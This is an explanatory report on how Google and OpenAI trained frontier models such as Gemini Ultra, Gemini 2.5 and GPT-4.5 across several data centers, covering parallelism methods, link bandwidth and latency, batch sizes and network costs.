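# How Google, Microsoft and OpenAI train frontier AI models across several data centers

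## What does it mean to train one model across several data centers?

Multi-datacenter training means training one AI model at the same time on chips in two or more data centers that a single company controls. Google's Gemini Team (2023) reported in *Gemini* that it trained Gemini Ultra, then Google's most capable model, this way. OpenAI did the same for GPT-4.5, which came out in early 2025. Google and Microsoft have since built or planned fiber networks for larger-scale training across data centers. Companies do this mostly because of the size of training runs. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026) write in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* that training now demands more power and space than a single data center has.

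A frontier AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for any input. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's predictions are good. This takes many thousands of specialized chips, either GPUs (graphics processing units, mostly from Nvidia) or Google's own TPUs (tensor processing units), which have to exchange data throughout training. Whether a company can put some of the chips in another building or another state depends on what data they exchange and how often.

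### One training step

Training repeats a cycle called the training step. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to large-scale training, divides this step into three parts for a model on one GPU. In the forward pass, the GPU runs a batch of data through the model to get its outputs. In the backward pass, it computes the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction and size of the adjustment each parameter needs. Then it updates the parameters. Large models use very large batches. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used batches of up to 63 million tokens (fragments of words) for its V3 model.

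No single chip could process that much text in a reasonable time, so engineers copy the model and divide the batch among the copies, a method called data parallelism. In Google's tutorial *Scale JAX training across multiple GPUs*, each GPU receives a different slice of the batch, runs the same model on it and contributes its gradient to a shared update.

The copies process different text, so they compute different gradients, and if each one applied only its own, they would become different models. A network operation called all-reduce prevents this by adding up all the gradients and returning the sum to every copy. With four copies, for example, each one splits its gradient into four quarters. The first copy collects and adds up all the first quarters, the second copy does the same with the second quarters, and so on. Each copy then sends its summed quarter to the other three, so all four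 have the complete sum. Each copy sends less than twice the size of one gradient and receives the same amount, and this would still be true with four hundred copies. The amount also doesn't grow with the batch, because the gradient has one number per parameter however much text it was computed from.

In synchronous training, all the copies combine gradients at every step and wait for one another before starting the next. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that every frontier model up to that time, including GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Grok, had used this method. It keeps the copies identical, which makes learning stable, but every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so a single chip running 10 percent slow makes the whole run 10 percent slow.

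### Why some of the work can travel and some cannot

Data parallelism alone doesn't work for large models because every chip would need enough memory for a full copy. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of an online textbook on scaling models, describes a common setup in which each parameter takes up 10 bytes, two for the parameter itself and eight for the data used to update it. Google's TPUv5p chip has 96 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold a model of at most roughly 9 billion parameters, and Behemoth has more than 200 times that many.

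One copy of the model therefore has to be split across many chips, which is called model parallelism. It has two main forms. Tensor parallelism splits each layer (one stage in the model's chain of calculations) so that each chip computes part of every layer. Pipeline parallelism gives whole layers to different chips, and each chip passes its intermediate results to the next chip.

The effect of distance depends on whether the chips can keep computing while data is in transit. With data parallelism they can, because the forward pass needs no communication between copies of the model, and in the backward pass the all-reduce for one layer can run in the background while the chips compute the gradient for the next. The textbook chapter describes this communication as off the "critical path". Communication in tensor parallelism is on the critical path, because a chip cannot begin its part of a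 layer until it has received the other chips' intermediate results. This happens in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes.

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer through fiber, the figure Epoch AI uses. If each layer of a hypothetical 100-layer model were split between two sites 100 km apart, every exchange between them would take at least half a millisecond. In the chapter's simplified version of a layer, the chips make four exchanges per step, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The 400 exchanges would happen one after another, adding at least about 0.2 seconds of waiting to every step, or 2 seconds if the sites were 1,000 km apart, not counting the time to send the data itself. Exchanging gradients between two such sites takes only about one round trip, which is 1 millisecond at 100 km and 10 milliseconds at 1,000 km. It still needs a very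 high-bandwidth link because the gradients are large.

Pipeline parallelism might tolerate a longer link better than tensor parallelism does, because it moves intermediate results only where one chip's layers end and the next chip's begin. Even so, Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run keeps both inside each site and sends only gradients between sites.

Google has used the same two-level plan. The clearest public numbers come from a small model. *Gemma* (2024) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on 16 pods, each a group of 256 TPUs with especially fast links to one another. Sixteen chips shared each copy of the model, which makes 16 copies per pod and 256 in all. Exchanges within each copy stayed inside its pod, and gradients went between pods over the ordinary data-center network. Gemini Ultra was trained the same way, with model parallelism inside "superpods" of 4,096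 chips and data parallelism across them. Some of those superpods were in different data centers, and the Gemini Team judged Google's network fast enough to keep training synchronous. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a later model that was still trained with synchronous data parallelism, across pods of 8,960 chips.

### Dividing a batch between unequal campuses

Data centers are rarely the same size, but data parallelism is easy to adapt to the difference. Patel and colleagues give the example of campus A with 100,000 GPUs and campus B with 75,000. They suggest giving campus B a batch about 75 percent as large as campus A's, then taking a weighted average of the results.

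With a batch of 70 million tokens, campus A gets 40 million and campus B gets 30 million. That is 400 tokens per chip at both campuses, so they finish together if their chips are the same kind. If each campus got 35 million tokens instead, campus A would be idle for a quarter of the time campus B needed, and each step would take about 17 percent longer.

The weights follow from the token counts. If g_A is the average gradient over campus A's tokens and g_B the average over campus B's, the combined gradient is

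g = (40 × g_A + 30 × g_B) / 70

If campus A computes a gradient of 0.20 for one parameter and campus B computes −0.10, the weighted average is about 0.071. A plain average would give 0.05, which is wrong because it counts each of campus B's tokens a third more than each of campus A's. The weighted figure is the average over all 70 million tokens, which is what a single data center would have computed from the same batch. Splitting a synchronous run this way therefore doesn't change the mathematics of training, apart from rounding, but it does change how long each step takes and how many things can fail.

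Patel and colleagues were considering distant campuses that combine their results less often than once per step. Epoch AI applies the same proportional rule to a run that combines results at every step.

### How far apart are "multiple data centers"?

The data centers can be from a few hundred meters to thousands of kilometers apart. The 1 km and 100 km cut-offs below come from Patel and colleagues, and the signal times are based on 5 microseconds per kilometer.

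| Rung | Distance between chips | One-way signal time |
|---|---|---|
| Building: one data hall structure | within the structure | a few microseconds at most |
| Campus: buildings on one property | under 1 km | under 5 microseconds |
| Region: several campuses | under 100 km | under 0.5 milliseconds |
| Distant regions | hundreds or thousands of km | 5 milliseconds per 1,000 km |

Meta's Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, is a current example of a campus. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings, connected by miles of fiber and working as a single machine. Meta trained its Muse models on the first phase. For a region, Patel and colleagues point to Google's sites in Nebraska and Iowa. Three are about 15 miles from each other around Omaha and Council Bluffs, and a fourth is about 50 miles away in Lincoln. The analysts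 rely on their own tracking of construction, and Google has not confirmed in its model reports that any run used that group of sites. As an example over a longer distance, Epoch AI mentions an Nvidia test that trained a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 km apart.

Companies seldom say which row of the table describes their training. Google's reports say that Gemini Ultra and Gemini 2.5 were trained in "multiple datacenters" but give no distances, and the phrase fits every row except the top one. Epoch AI infers that Gemini 2.5 used nearby buildings, which is plausible. The term "data center" also has no fixed meaning. Meta calls its whole New Albany site one data center, though another company might well have counted its buildings as several. The industry's newer term, "scale-across", does not help much either, because Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push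 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* defines it as covering links between buildings, campuses or regions.

Capacity announcements need even more care. Google Cloud advertises a network that can join 134,000 TPUs in one data center and more than a million "across multiple data center sites", and mentions globally distributed infrastructure in the same sentence. This describes what customers could connect and is not evidence that anyone has trained a model across continents this way.

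### One coordinator or none

A training run can be spread out geographically or in who controls it, and policy discussions often confuse the two. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes separate terms. In distributed training, one organization coordinates a run over several physically distant pools of chips. In decentralized training, many parties contribute chips and no central body is in charge.

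Kryś and colleagues sort models by the number of locations and the number of contributors. A single company, xAI, trained Grok 3 in a single place. GPT-4.5 had one coordinator and many sites. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the computing power the model required "was not available as part of one cluster", according to the transcript in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, and that OpenAI therefore had to turn to "multicluster training". He did not say in that passage how far apart the clusters were. Kryś and colleagues also count Gemini 1.5 as distributed, and they note that the distances are not public for either model. Gemini Ultra and Gemini 2.5 belong in the same group. Ultra's training was controlled centrally by one running program.

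Kryś and colleagues give INTELLECT-1, from the startup Prime Intellect, as an example of decentralized training. The model had about 10 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. Its contributors' GPUs were on different continents and communicated over the ordinary internet. They combined results only once every 38 minutes, using a low-communication method that lets copies of the model train separately for long stretches. INTELLECT-1 only partly met the definition of decentralized training, because when Kryś and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet run a training network without any central coordination.

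Writers use "decentralized" in different ways. Epoch AI applies it to a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run that a single company would coordinate across 23 sites, which Kryś and colleagues would call distributed. The claim that decentralized training is feasible at the frontier can therefore mean different things, depending on the writer.

The confusion matters because governments and researchers have proposed monitoring the largest training runs, and perhaps limiting them, by watching the sites where they happen. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), most of these proposals assume that frontier training happens in large data centers that inspectors can identify, an assumption that could fail within a decade if training keeps spreading out. Kryś and colleagues describe one way around the rules, which they call compute structuring. To stay under a legal threshold,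 a developer could divide a run into smaller jobs and place them with different cloud providers, none of which would see the whole run.

A single company controlled each of the runs that Google and OpenAI have disclosed, and the sites that analysts associate with such runs are very large. The smallest of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's plan draws 300 megawatts, about as much as 240,000 American households by the conversion that Kryś and colleagues use. A facility that someone hoped to keep off every register would have to be much smaller, and a frontier run would need many of them. People sometimes cite the disclosed runs as a precedent for training across small hidden sites, but success with a few huge, well-connected sites may not show that this is possible.

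## Which frontier models were trained across several data centers?

Public evidence indicates that at least four frontier models were trained across several data centers: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra (2023), Gemini 1.5 (2024) and Gemini 2.5 (2025), and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (2025). Google published a technical description of the Ultra run, and one of its executives discussed the locations with a journalist, whereas the most useful evidence for GPT-4.5 is only a few sentences from an OpenAI engineer in a recorded conversation. Neither company named a site or gave a distance in these statements, so it is easier to tell that a run was split than how far apart the data centers were.

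### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Google released Gemini 1.0 in three sizes and reported training across multiple data centers only for Ultra, the largest. According to *Gemini*, the middle size, Pro, needed a fraction of Ultra's resources and finished pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data, in a matter of weeks. Nano, the smallest, learned from larger Gemini models. Google trained Ultra on a large fleet of its own TPUv4 chips. It used newer TPUv5e chips for part of the Gemini family, but DCD, a data center trade publication, suggested that Google didn't yet have enough of them for Ultra.

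The TPUv4 chips sat in superpods of 4,096. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google builds one. The chips are grouped in cubes of 64, four along each edge, and each cube fills about one rack. Electrical cables link the chips inside a cube. Fiber runs from the faces of the cube to optical switches, which use tiny movable mirrors to direct the light to another cube.

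A full superpod has 64 cubes. Google can join cubes into whatever shape a job needs by moving the mirrors, which takes around 10 seconds. The Gemini Team kept a few cubes in every superpod as spares for breakdowns and maintenance, so each superpod used somewhat fewer than 4,096 chips. With two spare cubes, for example, it would have used 3,968.

The two halves of a TPUv4 superpod can exchange 25,600 gigabytes of data per second, based on figures from Jouppi and colleagues. That is about 205 Tbps, roughly the full capacity that Epoch AI gives for MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Splitting one superpod between two sites without slowing it down would take a link of that capacity, and each additional superpod split this way would need another.

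Google did not need to do this because it kept each copy of the model inside a superpod and sent only gradients between superpods. Its software scheduled these transfers in advance to overlap with computation as much as possible. The Gemini Team did not give the number of superpods in the run or the number of copies in each, so readers can't calculate from its description how many chips Ultra used.

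Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud, gave the clearest statement about location. He told DCD that Google trained Ultra "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", but declined to say how many locations there were. This is more specific than the technical report. Kurian distinguished the sites from the clusters inside them, which suggests that he meant campuses or something close to that, whereas a company could describe two neighboring buildings as two data centers.

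Kurian also said that the split would protect a training run if one location had a power problem. That works only if the locations don't all share a power supply, which is another hint that they were separate properties. Neither remark shows whether they were 5 km or 500 km apart.

DCD credited Google's optical switches with making the split possible. Conventional network equipment converts light into electrical signals and back at every hop, and optical switches avoid that delay. This explanation fits nearby sites better than distant ones. Epoch AI uses a figure of 28 microseconds for the conversion at one switch, about the time light takes to travel 5.6 km through fiber, so removing a few conversions would make a noticeable difference between buildings a few kilometers apart. At 100 km, the fiber alone adds 500 microseconds each way, which no switch can reduce. DCD expected to learn more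 about distance limits only when Google began selling the technology, which Kurian called "multi-host", to its cloud customers.

DCD also contrasted Ultra with Google's previous flagship, PaLM-2, which it described as a single-facility model without attributing the description to anyone at Google. The Gemini Team wrote that Ultra was a significant increase in scale over PaLM-2 and that this brought new infrastructure challenges, but it did not write that PaLM-2 was trained in one place. If DCD is right, Google went from one facility to several between two successive flagship models.

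### Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.5

Kryś and colleagues count Gemini 1.5 among the models trained across several data centers, and Google's later report, *Gemini 2.5*, is consistent with that. It lists two main changes to Google's pre-training software since Gemini 1.5, both concerning hardware faults. If Google had resumed training across data centers only with Gemini 2.5, the list would probably have included it. Gemini 2.5 was the first family that Google trained on the TPUv5p, so Gemini 1.5 was trained on different chips.

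Google states directly but briefly how it split the Gemini 2.5 run, without giving the number of TPUv5p pods or their locations. A TPUv5p pod has a little over twice as many chips as a TPUv4 superpod. According to Jouppi and colleagues, it has nearly four times the peak computing power, at 4.1 exaflops against 1.1. An exaflop is 10^18 calculations per second.

In 2026, Jouppi and colleagues at Google repeated the statement about Gemini 2.5, but they cite the Gemini 2.5 report for it, so this is not independent confirmation. They add that the Gemini 1.0 run was smaller. They also say that jobs of about 2,000 chips are popular, and that one pod of Ironwood, Google's 2025 chip, can run four of them at once. Much of Google's training therefore fits inside a single pod, and a run that needs several pods in different data centers is probably an exception.

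### How large was the Gemini 2.5 run?

Since Google didn't publish a pod count, Epoch AI estimated one. It started from the date of the model's announcement, from which it judged that training took between 5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 calculations. It then assumed that the run lasted 100 days, that each chip had a peak speed of 918 trillion calculations per second, and that the chips achieved 30 percent of that peak on average. The number of pods follows from these assumptions:

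pods = total calculations / (8,960 chips × 918 × 10^12 per second × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds)

The part in brackets is the number of calculations one pod can do in 100 days, about 2.1 × 10^25. Dividing by it gives about 2 pods at the low end and 23 at the high end. Epoch AI reports 2 to 20.

The power estimate starts from a measured average of 2,176 watts per four-chip server, or about 4.9 megawatts per pod. Allowances for peak load, other equipment, cooling and other overhead raise this to about 9.4 megawatts per pod. The whole run would then have drawn between 20 and 200 megawatts, with a central estimate of 40.

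Epoch AI's figure for the TPUv5p's peak speed looks too high. Jouppi and colleagues list the speed as 459 trillion calculations per second in both the 16-bit and 8-bit floating-point formats, exactly half of Epoch AI's figure. Changing only this input gives a range of about 5 to 47 pods and about 45 to 440 megawatts, so Epoch AI's range could be too low by a factor of two. The total number of calculations is even more uncertain, with estimates spanning a factor of ten.

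The formula also can't show where the pods were. Epoch AI wrote in a footnote that it suspected the pods were in two to four nearby buildings, and gave Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio, as a possible example. The main text of the article states without this hedge that Google split the Gemini 2.5 run across nearby buildings, but that claim rests on the suspicion in the footnote.

New Albany is a plausible location because SemiAnalysis found in 2024 that Google's cluster there already hosted the fourth, fifth and sixth generations of TPU. However, the fifth generation includes both the TPUv5e and the TPUv5p, and Google may have had TPUv5p pods elsewhere too. Kurian's description of Ultra weakly suggests that Gemini 2.5 was trained across separate sites, since if Google had already done this in 2023, it could have done so again. But the two runs used different chips, so where one took place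 is only weak evidence of where the other did.

If the run drew 40 megawatts and Google divided it among two to four buildings, each building supplied only 10 to 20 megawatts to the run. A building on a large campus can power many other jobs at the same time, so these estimates don't show that Google trained Gemini 2.5 at small, hidden 10-megawatt sites.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI published far less about GPT-4.5 than Google did about Gemini. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), has one sentence on the subject, stating that the company trained the model on "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers". The plural could refer to machines in several places or be a loose term for Microsoft's cloud hardware. Some viewers of the launch presentation took it as a hint that the computing power came from more than one location.

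OpenAI was more forthcoming in April 2025, in a recorded conversation about GPT-4.5's pre-training. Tootoonchian, the system architect, made his remark about multicluster training there. OpenAI lists him among the model's foundational contributors. He also said that OpenAI, which was aiming for another tenfold increase in scale, could not have trained GPT-4.5 on precisely the same systems as GPT-4. This implies that GPT-4 fit in one cluster, though he didn't say so outright.

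A cluster is a group of chips that share a fast network, so Tootoonchian's remark could refer to clusters in neighboring buildings on one campus. Outside observers have guessed that OpenAI used Microsoft's campus in Goodyear, Arizona, where they believe about 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs occupied three buildings. If each building had its own network, OpenAI would have needed multicluster training even on that single campus.

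The site would also have had about the right amount of computing power. The same observers estimate that one building with 32,000 of these GPUs could do about 10^26 calculations in three months at 40 percent of peak speed. Three buildings could do about 3 × 10^26, the figure they consider most natural for GPT-4.5. All of this is guesswork about an unnamed location, but it shows that "multicluster" training could take place at a single site.

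The clusters could also have been on separate campuses. A paper on power swings in AI data centers, which OpenAI staff co-wrote, describes large synchronous training jobs as taking up most of a data center "or even multiple datacenters in the same grid". This is only indirect evidence for GPT-4.5, since it describes large jobs in general. Data centers on the same grid can also be far apart, because some American grids cover many states.

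There is less evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across distant regions. Epoch AI quotes Microsoft promoting a network for training across "multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions", but that describes what the network is meant to allow, not how GPT-4.5 was trained. Kryś and colleagues classify the model as trained at many locations, which goes further than Tootoonchian's remark about clusters.

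The method is also less clear than Google's. The Gemini Team explained how it divided the work and said that training was synchronous. In his remark about clusters, Tootoonchian did not say how OpenAI had divided the model or whether the clusters combined their gradients at every step.

According to OpenAI's announcement, it trained GPT-4.5 on Microsoft's hardware, whereas Google trained Ultra on its own chips. For a regulator, the GPT-4.5 run differs from the compute structuring that Kryś and colleagues describe, because a single cloud provider could still have seen the whole run.

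The three runs with the most public detail compare as follows.

| Model | Developer's statements | Outside inference | Missing from those statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | TPUv4 superpods in multiple data centers and "multiple sites"; synchronous | DCD: its predecessor, PaLM-2, used a single facility | Number of superpods and sites; distances |
| Gemini 2.5 | Several 8,960-chip TPUv5p pods in multiple data centers; synchronous | Epoch AI: 2 to 20 pods, perhaps in 2 to 4 nearby buildings, drawing 20 to 200 megawatts | Number of pods and sites; distances |
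| GPT-4.5 | More than one cluster; Microsoft Azure hardware | Outside observers: perhaps the Goodyear campus | Number of clusters; locations; whether training was synchronous |

### Can the pattern be extended to later models?

None of these statements covers a model newer than Gemini 2.5, and Google and OpenAI may not have split every later flagship run across data centers. GPT-5 is one reason for caution, because Epoch AI infers that OpenAI used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI bases this on improvements in post-training, the training a model receives after pre-training.

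In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI spent around $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With better post-training techniques, OpenAI could get the same performance from $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. If OpenAI did cut its pre-training by a similar proportion, it may not have needed several clusters for GPT-5. Epoch AI did not expect the reduction to carry over to GPT-6.

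Chips have also improved. An Ironwood pod has 9,216 chips, each with a peak speed of 2,307 trillion calculations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, according to Jouppi and colleagues. Using these numbers in Epoch AI's formula, with its other assumptions unchanged, gives about one to nine Ironwood pods for a run the size of Gemini 2.5, compared with 5 to 47 pods of the older chip, so Google could fit the same run into far fewer buildings today. But developers tend to use such gains for larger runs, so better chips don't necessarily mean fewer split runs.

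Analysts have also described wider splits than the developers have confirmed. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2024 that Google could link its data centers in Ohio with those in Iowa and Nebraska to train one model on several gigawatts of power. New Albany, Ohio, is about 1,100 km in a straight line from Council Bluffs, Iowa, so a signal in optical fiber would take at least 5.5 milliseconds to travel between them. SemiAnalysis did not name a model trained that way.

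Some other companies' models are hard to classify. If Epoch AI is right that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in a few nearby buildings, Meta may have trained its Muse models in much the same way at Prometheus and described it differently. A list of "multi-datacenter" models based on the developers' own wording would include Gemini 2.5 but not Muse.

The phrase "trained across several data centers" may become even vaguer as training methods change. Companies now devote more computing power to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Google gave reinforcement learning a larger share of computing power for that model. Generating the attempts takes many running copies of the model, but the copies exchange little data while they work, and Epoch AI notes that this is easier to run in parallel than pre-training. A company could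 generate the attempts at a distant site and keep all pre-training on one campus. It could then truthfully announce that it had trained a model across several data centers, even though the link between them carried much less traffic than synchronous pre-training would need.

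## How much link capacity does a split training run need?

In a synchronous run split between sites, the links have to carry a whole gradient at every training step, so the capacity they need depends mostly on the size of the model and the length of the step. For a model with 2 trillion parameters and two sites 1,000 km apart, a link of about 130 terabits per second (Tbps, 10^12 bits per second) would keep each exchange to a quarter of a second. Epoch AI estimated that a hypothetical run with 72 trillion parameters would need links of 6 petabits per second (Pbps, 10^15 bits per second).

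### The time for one exchange

An exchange takes the time the signal spends in the fiber plus the time the equipment needs to put all the bits on the link:

T = (5 microseconds × L) + (N × b / B)

L is the length in kilometers of the fiber loop that joins the sites, N is the number of parameters, b is the bits per parameter and B is the bandwidth of each link in each direction. Two sites 1,000 km apart form a 2,000 km loop, so the first part, the distance delay, is 10 milliseconds. The second part is the time it takes to send the gradient. Epoch AI assumes 16 bits per parameter, so a model with 2 trillion parameters has a gradient of 32 terabits, which takes 3.2 seconds to send at 10 Tbps.

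The number of sites hardly affects the sending time, because the amount each participant sends in an all-reduce hardly depends on how many take part. On a ring of sites with traffic in both directions, each link carries a little less than one gradient in each direction. The number of model copies inside a site doesn't matter either, because the site can add up their gradients before sending the total to other sites.

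The table shows the sending time for three model sizes at 16 bits per parameter.

| Parameters | Gradient | At 10 Gbps | At 10 Tbps | At 1 Pbps | At 6 Pbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 billion | 5.4 terabits | 9 minutes | 0.5 s | 0.005 s | 0.001 s |
| 2 trillion | 32 terabits | 53 minutes | 3.2 s | 0.03 s | 0.005 s |
| 72 trillion | 1.15 petabits | 32 hours | 2 minutes | 1.2 s | 0.19 s |

If the link performs as rated, an exchange should pause training for at most T. The pause can be much shorter because most of the exchange can overlap with computation.

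### How long can a step be?

The length of a step is the number of tokens in the batch divided by the number of tokens the cluster processes per second. Doubling the batch therefore doubles the length of each step and halves the number of exchanges needed to process the same text. Larger batches help a company with slow links, but batches above a point called the critical batch size waste computing power.

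The gradient from a small batch is a rough estimate of the best adjustment to the parameters. More text improves the estimate, but once it is accurate enough, additional text is mostly redundant. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, give an equation for the number of training tokens D that a model needs to reach a given quality with batch size B:

D = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

D_min is the number of tokens the model would need with very small batches, and B_crit is the critical batch size. A batch one tenth of B_crit requires 10 percent more tokens than the minimum, and a batch equal to B_crit requires twice the minimum. Tripling the batch from there would double the token count again but cut the number of steps by only a third.

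Bergsma and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras trained about 400 language models to measure how the critical batch size grows. It rose with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens and didn't depend on the size of the model. For Google's language model BERT, which was trained on 85 billion tokens, the fit to their data gives a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens. This agrees well with earlier results from other researchers, who found that raising BERT's batch from about 8 million to 17 million tokens brought no speedup.

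Epoch AI extrapolated these results to a run on 2,000 trillion tokens and got a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. The largest model in the experiments had 3.3 billion parameters, and the largest dataset had about 550 billion tokens, roughly 3,600 times fewer than in Epoch AI's run. An extrapolation this long is sensitive to small changes in the fit. The 1.1 billion figure matches an exponent of 0.46, while a refit on all the data points gave about 0.5, which would raise the figure by roughly 40 percent.

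More recent experiments have used larger batches. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) compared optimizers, the rules that turn a gradient into a change to the parameters. AdamW, the usual choice and the one Bergsma and colleagues used, gave worse results at very large batch sizes. Two newer optimizers, Muon and SOAP, kept training stable and efficient at batches of up to 100 million tokens.

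The largest model in that comparison had 72 billion parameters and used a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's expert blocks. This design may help with large batches. If a model sends each token to 8 of its 256 experts, each expert processes about 3 percent of the batch, so a batch that is very large for the shared parts of the model can still be modest for the experts.

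Even so, 100 million tokens is less than a tenth of 1.1 billion. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta and Harvard, puts the critical batch size of recent large models at tens of millions of tokens. Epoch AI's figure might be right for a run of the size it imagined, but no experiment in these papers comes close to that figure.

### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example

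Epoch AI imagined 23 data centers in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity, connected by a 4,800 km fiber ring. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts and hold about 3.7 million GPUs. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, with 4 trillion active for any one token, and would train on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days. Epoch AI described this as a stress test, because a company with that much computing power would probably use much of it for work that is easier to spread out than pre-training.

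The length of a step follows from the batch size:

number of steps = 2,000 trillion tokens / 1.1 billion tokens per batch ≈ 1.8 million

step time = 100 days / 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds

Epoch AI wanted each exchange to take no more than 5 percent of that, or about a quarter of a second. With links of 6 Pbps, the formula gives:

sending time = 72 trillion × 16 bits / 6 Pbps ≈ 0.19 seconds

distance delay = 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km = 0.024 seconds

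Each exchange takes about 0.22 seconds in total, or 4.5 percent of a step. (On a 23-site ring, each link carries 22/23 of the gradient in each direction, or 1.1 petabits, a negligible difference.) If the chips sat idle during every exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. Overlapping the exchanges with computation would shorten the delay.

Epoch AI also checked several other possible bottlenecks. Signal conversion in the switches would add less than a millisecond for the whole ring. The smallest site would have about 1,530 server racks with a combined network capacity of 44 Pbps, enough to feed its two 6 Pbps links and still serve its own buildings. Transmission errors would force about one retry per exchange, adding about a millisecond. This last estimate assumes links with very few errors, and Li and colleagues' results suggest it is optimistic.

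An ordinary internet connection would be far too slow for this run. Epoch AI considers an enterprise connection with a bandwidth of 10 Gbps and a latency of 100 milliseconds, which could send the gradient of a 560-million-parameter model in one second. For the 72-trillion-parameter model, each exchange would take 32 hours, and the run's 1.8 million exchanges would take more than 6,000 years. To use such connections, developers have to exchange far less data, which is the purpose of low-communication training.

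The 5 percent figure leaves out computing power that splitting the run may waste. Bergsma and colleagues define the critical batch size as the one at which a run needs twice as many tokens as it would with very small batches. About half of the computing power in Epoch AI's example would therefore go toward finishing in fewer steps. Some of that waste would also occur at a single 10-gigawatt campus, since any cluster of that size needs large batches to keep its chips busy. But a single campus has faster connections between its chips, so it could probably use a smaller batch.

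### What would the network cost?

Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost about $410 million. Burying 4,800 km of cable accounts for $290 million of that, at about $53,000 per kilometer for digging and $6,700 for the fiber. The cable would need about 120 pairs of glass strands, each pair carrying 64 wavelengths of light at 800 Gbps each, or about 51 Tbps per pair. The remaining $120 million pays for 240 switches at each site, at roughly $20,000 apiece.

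Building the data centers would cost about $90 billion, and the server racks would cost about $150 billion more. The network would add less than 1 percent to the construction cost alone.

In a footnote, Epoch AI says it excluded amplifiers and repeaters from this estimate and expects them to add only $2.4 million to $4.8 million. That looks too low. Patel and colleagues write that light fades in long fibers and needs an amplifier every 60 to 100 km. With amplifiers every 100 km, a 4,800 km ring of 120 fiber pairs would have about 5,800 points where a pair needs amplifying. Epoch AI's higher figure allows only about $830 for each point, which would have to cover both directions, power and housing.

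Epoch AI's estimate also omits long-distance transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light for the fiber and back again. A 6 Pbps link needs 7,500 transceivers at each end if each one carries 800 Gbps, so the 23 links would need 345,000. At an illustrative price of $5,000 each, they would cost $1.7 billion, about four times as much as everything else in the network. The whole network would then cost a little over 2 percent as much as constructing the data centers, which is still a small share but a larger one than Epoch AI calculated.

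The hops on the ring average about 210 km, which is within the 120 to 500 km range that Patel and colleagues give for transceivers that plug directly into ordinary data-center switches. Longer hops would need transponders, which cost much more. Epoch AI gives no price for permits but expects arranging them across state lines to be complex.

### Is latency or bandwidth the limit?

In 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that it was reasonable to assume links of 5 Pbps between campuses in the same region and 1 Pbps between regions in the near future. They had in mind models with more than 100 trillion parameters. At 4 bytes per parameter, sites training a 100-trillion-parameter model would have to exchange 400 terabytes, which takes 0.64 seconds at 5 Pbps. Patel and colleagues considered this acceptable because distant sites in the schemes they described would combine their results only every few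 steps.

They nevertheless expected latency, not bandwidth, to be the longer-term limit. They reasoned that most of the cost of a fiber route is permits and digging, so a company can add capacity cheaply once it has a trench. In their example, laying 1,000 fiber pairs between Phoenix and Dallas costs only slightly more than laying 200. A company can't buy lower latency in the same way, because the speed of light in glass is fixed.

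The formula doesn't support this view at the capacities they assumed. At 1 Pbps, the same 400 terabytes would take 3.2 seconds to send. Patel and colleagues give 43 milliseconds for a round trip between the US East and West Coasts, so sending the data would take about 75 times as long as the round trip. In Epoch AI's example, sending the data takes about eight times as long as the distance delay, and the links would need about 48 Pbps for the two to be equal.

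Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in a 2024 forecast. It considered an 11,000 km loop joining major American data centers and a relatively inefficient exchange in which data travels around the loop twice, with a delay of 110 milliseconds. Sending the gradient of a 16-trillion-parameter model through a single 51.2 Tbps switch would take about 5 seconds, some 45 times the delay. Epoch AI expected links of 4 to 20 Pbps to be achievable by 2030, and concluded that neither latency nor bandwidth was likely to limit training as much as electricity.

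The cost argument is also weaker than it sounds. At Epoch AI's price of about $57 per pair per kilometer, 200 pairs cost about $11,000 per kilometer and 1,000 pairs cost about $57,000. With digging included, the larger cable costs about 70 percent more for five times the capacity, which is a good deal but more than a slight increase. The number of transceivers also grows in proportion to the capacity the company actually uses.

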